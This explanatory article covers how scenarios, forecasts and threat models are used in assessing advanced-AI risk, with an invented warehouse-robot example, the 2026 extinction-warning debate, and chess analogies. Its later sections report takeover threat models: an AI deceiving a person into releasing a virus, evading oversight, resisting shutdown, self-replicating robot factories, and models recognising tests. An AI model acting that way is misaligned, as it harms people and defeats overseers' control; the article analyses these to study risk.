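# Hypothetical scenarios in forecasting and threat modelling of advanced AI

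## Stories, scenarios, forecasts and threat models

Hypothetical scenarios are accounts of events that have not happened but could. People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on them because the gravest harms under discussion, such as human extinction, have never occurred, so there are no statistics on them. The accounts range from films about robot uprisings to tables in which specialists estimate the probability of each step of a cyberattack. Governments read several kinds together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, drew on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Scenarios differ from forecasts, however, and judging one by the standards of the other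 leads to mistakes.

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. In the Italian commedia dell'arte it covered the plot, scenery, props and backstage instructions. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, connect its use in the study of the future with Herman Kahn, a strategist who worked through possible wars at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Hollywood had by then replaced the word with "screenplay". Kahn reportedly liked the word because it emphasised creating a story or myth more than forecasting.

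Spaniol and Rowland reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario", most of them from one school of scenario planning. They found more agreement than scholars have suggested in decades of complaints that nobody agrees what a scenario is. On the shared definition, scenarios are possible and plausible narratives about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and they come in sets whose members are real alternatives to one another. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, for any described sequence of events that could happen, with or without a probability, even if it is the only one described.

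A forecast states how likely a defined event is by a given date, so that people can score it later. Climate scientists distinguish forecasts from scenarios. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods". Under the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A writer who offers one detailed, dated future as a best guess is therefore combining the two into a scenario forecast.

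### One warehouse, five accounts

Suppose that a company runs a warehouse where forty mobile robots carry shelves to human packers. A supervisor at the control desk orders every robot to stop, and the robots keep moving. (The warehouse is invented, and so is every number attached to it.)

A screenwriter would turn a warehouse robot's failure to stop into a siege, in which robots that resent their orders bar the loading doors and a packer saves the night shift. The audience would get a clear picture of disobedient robots but no idea how often robots fail to stop, because the screenwriter included the failure to serve the plot.

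Scenario planning means building several contrasting futures to test plans against, usually without probabilities. The company's planners use it for a narrower question, whether one supervisor can safely run the night shift. They write three futures for 2030 and assign no probabilities to them. In the first, the robots stop reliably but trained staff are scarce. In the second, the manufacturer has gone bankrupt and software updates have stopped. In the third, robots from rival makers share the floor, and some do not stop when ordered because they cannot process the order's format. The planners test the one-supervisor plan against each future and find that it fails in the third, where somebody has to walk over and disable a robot by hand, so they budget for a second person.

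A forecaster has to write something plainer, such as "There is a 1% chance that during 2027 at least one robot at this site travels more than two metres after a stop order." In January 2028 anyone with the robots' logs can check whether this happened. *Claim* (VipulNaik, 2014), an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the usual scoring methods, of which the quadratic one is the simplest. The penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster loses 0.0001 if no robot travels that far after a stop order and 0.9801 if one does. A colleague who said 3% would lose only 0.0009 if the event did not happen, so a single result barely distinguishes the two, and it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

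A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and which safeguards stand in the way. To build one for the robots, a security engineer asks who could make them ignore the stop order. One candidate is a dismissed technician whose password still works. The technician could log in, install software that discards stop orders, and wait for a busy shift. The engineer lists a safeguard against each step: cancelling passwords on the day of dismissal, a check that rejects unapproved software, and a backup wall switch that cuts the motors by radio.

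Sources differ on whether a threat model requires an adversary. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm, but notes that some sources include threats without one. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues uses a broad definition that covers any way in which people could exploit or misuse a system, or in which the system could "otherwise cause harm". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models, uses "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Under the strict definition, a robot that runs over people's feet because it missed an order in a wireless dead spot is not a threat,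 since no one intended the harm.

A safety engineer's risk model includes both the dead spot and the technician. Touzet and colleagues describe risk modelling as laying out the causal paths from a source of danger to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. They say a well-formed path should include the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. In the warehouse, packers are on the floor beside robots carrying 300-kilogram shelves. The supervisor orders a stop, but the robots keep going. Someone hits the backup switch, which fails, and a robot crushes a packer's foot. Engineers often draw such paths as fault trees and event trees.

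Companies that sign the European code commit to writing scenarios for each serious risk, modelling the risk from those scenarios, and then estimating its probability and severity. The estimates can be labels such as "moderate" rather than numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, observes that qualitative assessments generally use adjectives. Adjectives are hard to check afterwards and cannot be used in later calculations.

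### Risk as an answer to three questions

Touzet and colleagues build on a definition of risk from nuclear-era engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Together, the three answers form a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the set of all such triplets. The warehouse accounts fill in different parts of the triplet.

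| Account | What can happen? | How likely is it? | How bad would it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | A siege by robots | Nothing | Whatever the plot needs |
| Planning scenarios | Three contrasting futures | Left out on purpose | Described for each future |
| Forecast | One defined event | 1% in 2027 | Nothing |
| Threat model | Steps from the technician to the harm | Often nothing, sometimes a rough ranking | Usually named |
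| Risk model | Every path the engineer can think of | An estimate for each path | An estimate for each path |

The blank in the forecaster's row matters because the forecast resolves the same way whether the robot rolls three metres down an empty aisle or hits a packer.

Kaplan and Garrick call a list of scenarios and their damage, without probabilities, a hazard rather than a risk. The ocean, for example, is a hazard, but crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk, while crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries little. By this usage, the film, the planning scenarios and many threat models describe hazards, and such a description can be perfectly accurate without establishing how large the risk is.

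Many engineers shorten the definition to probability multiplied by consequence, which TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives as an often-used version. Kaplan and Garrick objected to it. If the warehouse has a 0.1 chance each year of a scrape that costs €1,000 and a 0.00001 chance of a disaster that costs €10 million, both multiply out to €100 a year. Few managers would treat them alike, and for dangers on the scale of extinction the product hides nearly everything that people argue about. Kaplan and Garrick keep the two scenarios separate.

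Kaplan and Garrick also took up an objection that critics had raised against a famous American study of reactor accidents. The critics argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis leaves some out, and that the worrying scenarios are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point but noted that it applies equally to the analysis of whatever people would build in place of reactors. They proposed adding a line called "other" to the list and estimating its probability. Analysts always know that nothing in "other" has happened yet, because it would then have its own line. That is some evidence of a low probability for a warehouse with twenty years of records, but very little for a kind of AI system that is a few months old, so the probability of "other" for such a system should probably be large.

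The number p can be a frequency or a probability. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. In their example, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A manufacturer with logs from a thousand warehouses can measure the frequency with which robots ignore stop orders. There are no logs for a machine that does not exist, so a probability assigned to its behaviour is a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick considered this acceptable because there is nothing else to use without enough data, but readers cannot tell from the number alone which kind it is.

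### Multiplying along a chain

The path that ends with the injured packer has three steps. The probability that the robots ignore a stop order is 0.01 a year. If they do, the backup switch fails with probability 0.1. If the switch fails, a robot hurts someone with probability 0.2.

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 a year

That is about one injury in 5,000 years at this site, or one a year across 5,000 sites like it. The 0.1 and the 0.2 are conditional probabilities, each the probability of one event given that others have happened. In general, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

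The combined probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0002. Under the conjunction rule, several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone. Each detail that a writer adds to a story therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, although readers often feel that the detail makes the story more likely.

The rule applies to one path at a time. The probability that a robot hurts someone by any path is at least as large as the probability of the most likely path, and usually larger, because there are other paths. So a critic who shows that one detailed story of disaster is improbable has shown little about how likely the disaster is. A story may also have a probability close to zero even if every step sounds reasonable, because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together.

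The 0.1 deserves more suspicion than the other figures. Suppose that the engineer got it by testing the switch on ordinary days, when it failed one time in ten. The calculation needs something else, the chance that the switch fails on a day when the robots are already ignoring orders. The two figures agree only if the failures are independent. But suppose that the control desk and the switch send their signals through the same wireless router, and that a dead router is behind every ignored order. The switch then fails whenever the order does:

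0.01 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year

The risk is ten times higher, though the switch's test results are the same as before. Even if the router causes only one in five ignored orders, the switch fails with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the risk is 0.00056, nearly three times the original.

A competent adversary deliberately creates a common cause of failure. The dismissed technician would disable both the switch and the stop order, and would choose a crowded hour, which also raises the 0.2. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence. They add that attackers learn, so a hundred failed phishing attempts shape the next one.

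### What a hypothetical is for

People put hypotheticals to at least four uses, and failure means something different in each.

Sometimes a story only has to show that something is possible. If the manufacturer insists that its robots cannot move after a stop order, one sound account of a robot that does refutes the claim, even if this would happen only once a century. For example, the robot might be restarting when the order arrives and never register it. The account fails if one of its steps cannot occur, for example because the motors stay locked during a restart. The film fails for the same reason if its robots hold the doors for a week on batteries that last eight hours.

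Other stories illustrate a mechanism. Suppose the manufacturer trained the robots to move as many parcels per hour as possible, and every stop reduces the number moved. A story in which the robots learn to delay their stops makes that pressure easy to understand. The writer can invent the date and the floor plan, but the causal link has to hold. The story fails if that kind of training does not produce delay, or if the robots disobey for some other reason added for drama.

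Planning scenarios can be useful even if they all turn out false, provided that they expose the weakness in the one-supervisor plan. They fail if the plan succeeds in every scenario, or if the planners find a weakness and nobody changes anything. VipulNaik argued in 2014 that most of the effort on AI should go into scenarios of this sort, because the uncertainty was so great that numbers from unaided experts gave a false impression of precision. VipulNaik conceded that people who write detailed scenarios may get lost in a make-believe world of their own. One commenter asked why anyone should have to choose between scenarios and forecasts, and whether the resulting understanding would affect anybody's actions.

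Predictions fail when they score badly over many cases or are too vague to score. Long-range forecasts are also hard to check, since no one can wait a century to see whether a forecast was good. VipulNaik's remedy was to record near- and medium-term forecasts as well, so that forecasters have something to learn from.

A text can serve several of these purposes, but serving one well doesn't mean it serves the others. The story of the restarting robot shows that a robot can miss an order, but it is not a reason to raise the estimate from 0.01 to 0.05. Similarly, a forecast that the chance of a robot siege in 2027 is nearly zero doesn't help an engineer who has just noticed that the backup switch and the control desk share a router.

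## Robot uprisings and the extinction warnings of September 2026

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which took it from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are factory-made workers of artificial flesh. The managers who sell them hope to free people from work and largely succeed, after which people stop having children. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Čapek was writing about mass production and inventors who lose control of what they make.

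In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends a killer back in time to prevent the birth of the survivors' future leader. The film is a chase thriller, and the computer's decision takes up only a few lines of dialogue. The plot drew on Cold War audiences' existing fear that governments would let machines control nuclear weapons. In September 2026, on *Cineplexity*, a programme on the American radio network NPR, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) discussed why *The Terminator* and other old films about killer AI now felt more real.

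The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a different kind of disaster in 2003. Someone tells an extremely capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press article, retold the case for a general audience and quoted Bostrom's moral, that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence "because we might get it". (A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.)

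The machine in Bostrom's paperclip scenario has no feelings. It destroys people because they are in the way and because it can use their matter to make paperclips. Treating it kindly would change nothing, so the remedy would have to be a better goal, or a machine too weak to pursue a bad one so far. Čapek's robots rebel against their masters and Cameron's computer sees people as enemies, so viewers of those stories may overlook this danger and conclude that machines without feelings, or without missiles, would be safe.

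Bostrom used paperclips to illustrate a mechanism, and any goal that the machine can always serve better with more resources would work as well. This answers critics' occasional objection that no one would build such a machine. A larger gap in the case is Bostrom's stipulation that the machine can overcome everyone who tries to stop it. Most of the argument in September 2026 was about whether a real machine could.

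### A resignation and a percentage

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, put the thread's views at more than 150 million two days later. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, put them at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. A view is counted each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read the thread was much smaller. Some of the people it reached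 do not normally follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and a friend of Forlini's who covers the arts for a local newsroom asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Forlini attributes the different reaction this time partly to the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which gave people a concrete case of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which a year of AI news had since dried out. Lambert also pointed to ordinary publicity. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and a well-known forecaster of AI disaster appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

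Coxon's thread was mainly about what other people believe. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He also wrote, in a passage that Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quoted at length, that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. He was well placed to report this, and within 72 hours Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* had collected similar alarms from nine AI researchers and executives, including him. But experts' sincere belief is only indirect evidence that they are right. Coxon also did not accuse Anthropic of a particular lapse. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to win would do later.

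The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put his subjective probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Later accounts of the figure often omitted two qualifications. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that it was Hubinger's personal view and not an official Anthropic estimate, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* noted that he called the risk from existing models low.

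Journalists reported Hubinger's estimate alongside other people's under the label p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported further figures, and CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* added one from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor. These figures do not all refer to the same outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warned that some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

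| Who | Figure | Probability of what? | Deadline or condition in the report | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Outlook India |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None | Axios |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not defined | None | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios |
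| Max Tegmark | "Way above 50%" | People lose control of AI | In the next few decades, if there is an unfettered race to build superintelligent robots | CBS News |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined | None | Axios |

Of the estimates in the table, only Hubinger's has both a clear event and a date. Tegmark's figure is five times as large, but it covers a milder event, over a longer period, under a condition that may never hold. Averaging the estimates would therefore be meaningless. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, agreed that any figure is a wild guess but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Lambert thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but took AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously.

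Axios also described how differently the numbers sound outside the field. Researchers may use 10% to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since an aircraft maker has flight records to work from. But someone who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die has as much reason for caution as someone who has measured a 10% crash rate. The main doubt is whether the evidence supports the 10% estimate.

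### "How, exactly?"

The day after the resignation, Axios raised the public's question of how exactly AI would kill everyone. Coxon admitted needing to work on the answer and wrote, in a post that the Los Angeles Times quoted, that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

Critics wanted different kinds of detail. Forlini called the thread vague and without proof, and asked for screenshots, emails, specific projects to shut down and laws to pass. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon had revealed nothing about the companies that was not already public. These are reasonable complaints about a whistleblower, but they have little bearing on extinction, because whether a company follows its safety rules does not determine whether it builds something lethal.

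Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a more basic objection in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN report on Scripps News. Khlaaf said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong, and that claims that aren't falsifiable resemble religious arguments. The report contrasted the warnings with Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, which an outsider can check by asking whether SpaceX has a working vehicle, a lander or a base.

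Hubinger's forecast fails Khlaaf's test if only its final outcome counts as evidence. If AI kills everyone, no one will be left to score the forecast. If humanity is alive in September 2036, the quadratic rule gives a forecaster who said 10% a penalty of 0.01 and one who said 0.1% a penalty of 0.000001. Both penalties are small, so survival would be little evidence against either forecast. But the same objection applies to the claim that the risk is negligible, which is no easier to refute while people are alive.

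As with the rocket, the intermediate steps are easier to check. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure progress on each of these. Coxon, for example, said that models which recognise when someone is testing them had gone from science fiction to a routine part of the work. A forecaster who expects extinction within a decade should expect the remaining capabilities to appear well before then, and should lower the estimate if they do not. If they do appear, that would show only that some necessary conditions were in place. Hubinger's post did not include any such markers, so Khlaaf's complaint is reasonable on this point.

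### Example paths and their critics

Some of the people who give these warnings have described how extinction could happen. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told CNN that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. As evidence, Larsen said that scientists already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that an AI with access to an automated biological laboratory might not need to trick anyone. Soares also described robots building power plants and factories, which then build more robots, until the system no longer depends on people and they therefore cannot switch it off.

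Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a virus is much harder than having a design for one. Xing compared it to assembling Lego without instructions, since one misplaced piece ruins the whole, and said that the order of assembly, the temperature and the surroundings all matter. If it were easy, Xing argued, drug design would be easy too. Xing added that blueprints for chemical weapons are available online, yet the weapons are rare because of laws, policing and controls on supplies. On robots, the CNN report noted that Musk's company had repeatedly missed its own dates for selling even one consumer model.

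Khlaaf made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, whose facilities are not connected to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive. This supports Khlaaf's point that software alone was not enough, but it also shows that isolating a facility protects it only as far as the people working there can be relied on. Larsen's path depends on the same weakness. RAND researchers, whose report the Los Angeles Times summarised, also considered nuclear use by AI impossible at present, but allowed that this could change.

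The discussion goes in a circle. The warning is empty if Coxon gives no path, but if Larsen gives one, a specialist finds the step that would probably fail. Soares then says that the warning never depended on a particular path, because the system to worry about could start "from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Xing calls this "handwaving", acceptable in conversation but not as a basis for law, which needs a chain of physical evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Soares does give a specific story of disaster in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The story takes up one of the book's three parts and is presented as only an example. People who worry about engineered pandemics also have a reason not to share their best examples.

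Both sides can leave such an exchange feeling that they have won. Suppose a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 10% describes five paths to it, and critics convince everybody that none of the five has a probability above 0.1%. Together the five account for at most 0.5 percentage points. The other 9.5 points belong to scenarios that nobody has listed, a category that Kaplan and Garrick called "other". The critics have shown that every example is very unlikely, but this barely lowers the total. The forecaster's estimate now depends almost entirely on paths that no one has described, and the forecaster owes the audience some reason for believing in them.

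Refuting examples is useful when they all fail at the same step, because other paths will probably meet that step too. If they fail for unrelated reasons, another path may well succeed. Xing's objection identifies a shared obstacle. Viruses, chemical weapons and robot factories all require someone or something to obtain materials, run physical processes that often go wrong, and avoid the authorities for long enough to finish. Most ways of killing everyone, including ways not yet thought of, would face this obstacle. However, the record Xing cites is of controls stopping people, so it is weak evidence of how the same controls would fare against something much more capable than the people who designed them.

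The disagreement is therefore about how far intelligence can make up for a lack of hands, materials and time. The best-known argument that it can make up for a great deal uses chess.

### Losing to a stronger player

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, compares a superintelligence to Stockfish 17, a leading chess program. A person who plays against Stockfish can easily predict that it will win but cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as Stockfish. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that as AI systems that steer events in the real world get smarter, their actions become harder to predict but their success in achieving their goals becomes easier to predict. If they are right, someone can have good grounds to predict extinction without being able to describe exactly how it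 would happen.

They are right about the logic. Confidence in an outcome can exceed confidence in any particular route to it, and chess proves this even though its rules are completely known. What chess players have, however, is a record of results. The Elo rating system turns that record into a forecast. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

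1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Elo ratings of about 3500 for the chess program AlphaZero and about 2500 for a grandmaster. The difference, D = 1000, gives AlphaZero an expected score of 0.997. Confidence in that figure is based on a great many games. Neither a superintelligence nor humanity has a rating, and they have played no games against each other, so the size of D for them has to come from some other argument.

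Chess also starts with equal armies, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the factories, soldiers and laboratories, and an escaped AI with some computers. The forum essay tries to estimate the effect of such a handicap. At roughly 200 rating points per pawn, losing a queen should cut AlphaZero to about 1500, giving the grandmaster an expected score of 0.997. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested the idea by playing against Stockfish with pieces missing from its side. Titotal, whose rating of around 1100 is modest for a club player, needed about 20 games to get a draw with Stockfish a rook down, and another 30 to win. A large enough handicap can therefore let an ordinary player beat a superhuman one, but titotal had about fifty tries against an opponent that never learned from them, and humanity might get only one.

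Stockfish is also poorly suited to the purpose because it assumes perfect replies, against which a side that is a rook down has no good plan. Programmers have since built versions of another program, Leela, that assume the opponent will make human mistakes and try to provoke them. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met these bots in a long-format match, mostly with the bots a rook down and with prize money for wins and draws. For decades, people had taken for granted that a master could win with an extra rook. After the match, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) described this as no longer guaranteed. The size of handicap that protects the weaker side thus depends on what the stronger side has learned about its opponent, and a figure worked out against one program may greatly overstate the weaker side's safety against the next. No one knows what real-world resources,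 such as an army or a supply of virus samples, would be equivalent to a rook.

A further assumption is that skill carries over from one domain to another, but the chess program Stockfish cannot run a laboratory. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that AI systems that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest, and cites a finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores. Alexander adds that cruise ships are bigger than people, even though "big" can mean several things. This answers the first half of Pinker's point well but the second half less well, because most benchmarks test what a system can do on a computer. A chess program can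 work through millions of positions without physical experiments because the rules determine exactly what follows from each move. The rules of virology are only partly known, and learning more takes experiments, which can fail, take time and may attract attention. More intelligence would reduce the number of experiments needed, but nobody knows by how much.

Chess also has rules that protect the stronger player. The human may not unplug the machine, get help from other people or consult another program, and the organisers of the Leela match took steps to prevent cheating. Outside a tournament, people could do all of these things, and using other AI systems against a rogue one might be their most important advantage, provided that those systems stayed on their side. The AI would not be bound by rules either, and could deceive people, bribe them or copy itself. Removing the rules makes the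 result harder to predict in both directions, which weakens the chess argument because its appeal is that the result is easy to predict.

Finally, chess players have opposing goals by definition, so the analogy doesn't show whether an AI would want something incompatible with human survival. It also doesn't show what people would do before such a system exists. A review of the book in Lawfare lists both among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, along with whether a misaligned AI would win. The chess argument is relevant only to whether the AI would win, and people could lose without dying. To explain why losing would mean death, Soares relies on the mechanism in Bostrom's paperclip case. He argues that an AI that does better with more computers, and has no reason to keep the planet habitable, would by default make it uninhabitable for people.

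## What imagining an event does to judgments of its probability

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that how easily people can picture an event affects how likely they think it is, even when they have learned nothing new about it. A laboratory worker being tricked into releasing a virus, for example, is easier to picture than extinction by a method that nobody can describe. The effect can push estimates up or down, so people on both sides of the September 2026 argument have reason to check their own estimates as well as their opponents'.

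### Imagining an outcome

People who lack statistics often rely on memory. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In experiments with 877 participants, what came to mind generally agreed with real frequencies, which is presumably why people use the shortcut. But other things also affect what comes to mind, and they bias judgments in predictable directions.

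In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median answer was 4.7. The second figure should have been at least as large as the first, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" are easier to think of.

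An event that someone has recently imagined also comes to mind easily. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Earlier researchers had found that people gave higher estimates for hypothetical events after explaining them, and attributed this to the causal connections people make while explaining. Carroll therefore had some of the students explain the result as well as imagine it. Their predictions did not differ from those of the students who only imagined it, so imagining the result was apparently enough.

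Carroll's second experiment had less consistent results. He asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Perhaps a bowl game is easier for fans to picture than a season record, which is only a count. With 93 students, the difference may also be due to chance.

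The effect extends to people's expectations about their own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of their 1985 study) describes experiments that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Wishful thinking doesn't explain the arrest result, since hardly anyone wants to be arrested. In another experiment, about 47% of homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television later subscribed, against about 20% of those who had only heard about the benefits. The subscriptions are weaker evidence about probability, because imagining cable television may have made people want it.

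Sherman and colleagues then asked what happens when an event is hard to imagine. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, aching muscles and severe headaches. Others read about a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the disease with the unfamiliar symptoms made catching it seem less likely.

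Imagination can therefore bias estimates downwards too. When Soares describes an AI that arms itself from almost nothing, many listeners will try to picture the steps, fail, and conclude that it could not happen. If a virologist who knows what each step involves also fails, that is some evidence against the scenario, but most other people's failure mainly shows that they are unfamiliar with the subject.

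Imagining an event can also improve estimates of its risk. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study in which Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues paired facts about the pandemic with imagined consequences, and people's perception of the risk improved. Carroll's students had no such facts to go with the victory they imagined. Most AI catastrophes also lack equivalent figures, so there is less to constrain what people imagine.

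### When details make a story seem likelier

Most scenarios contain several connected events, which can lead to another error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a description of a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The undergraduates had to choose which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of them. This mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, breaks the conjunction rule that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone.

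Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged how well each statement fitted Linda. Feminism fits her and bank work does not, so adding feminism improves the match while making the statement less probable. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

In scenarios, the added detail is more often a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., the share who made the error fell to 29%, so much of the error came from the connection between age and heart attacks. A motive can also make an event seem more probable. Students who read that a convicted smuggler "killed one of his employees to prevent him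 from talking to the police" ranked this as more probable, on average, than other students ranked the statement that he had killed an employee, which gave no motive.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, mentioning a cause tends to raise estimates of an event's probability when the cause explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and is one the reader would not have thought of. Scenario writers look for causes with these properties because they make a story interesting.

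Expertise did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient was a woman with blood clots in her lungs, which typically cause shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across problems like this, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the unusual and typical symptoms together as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

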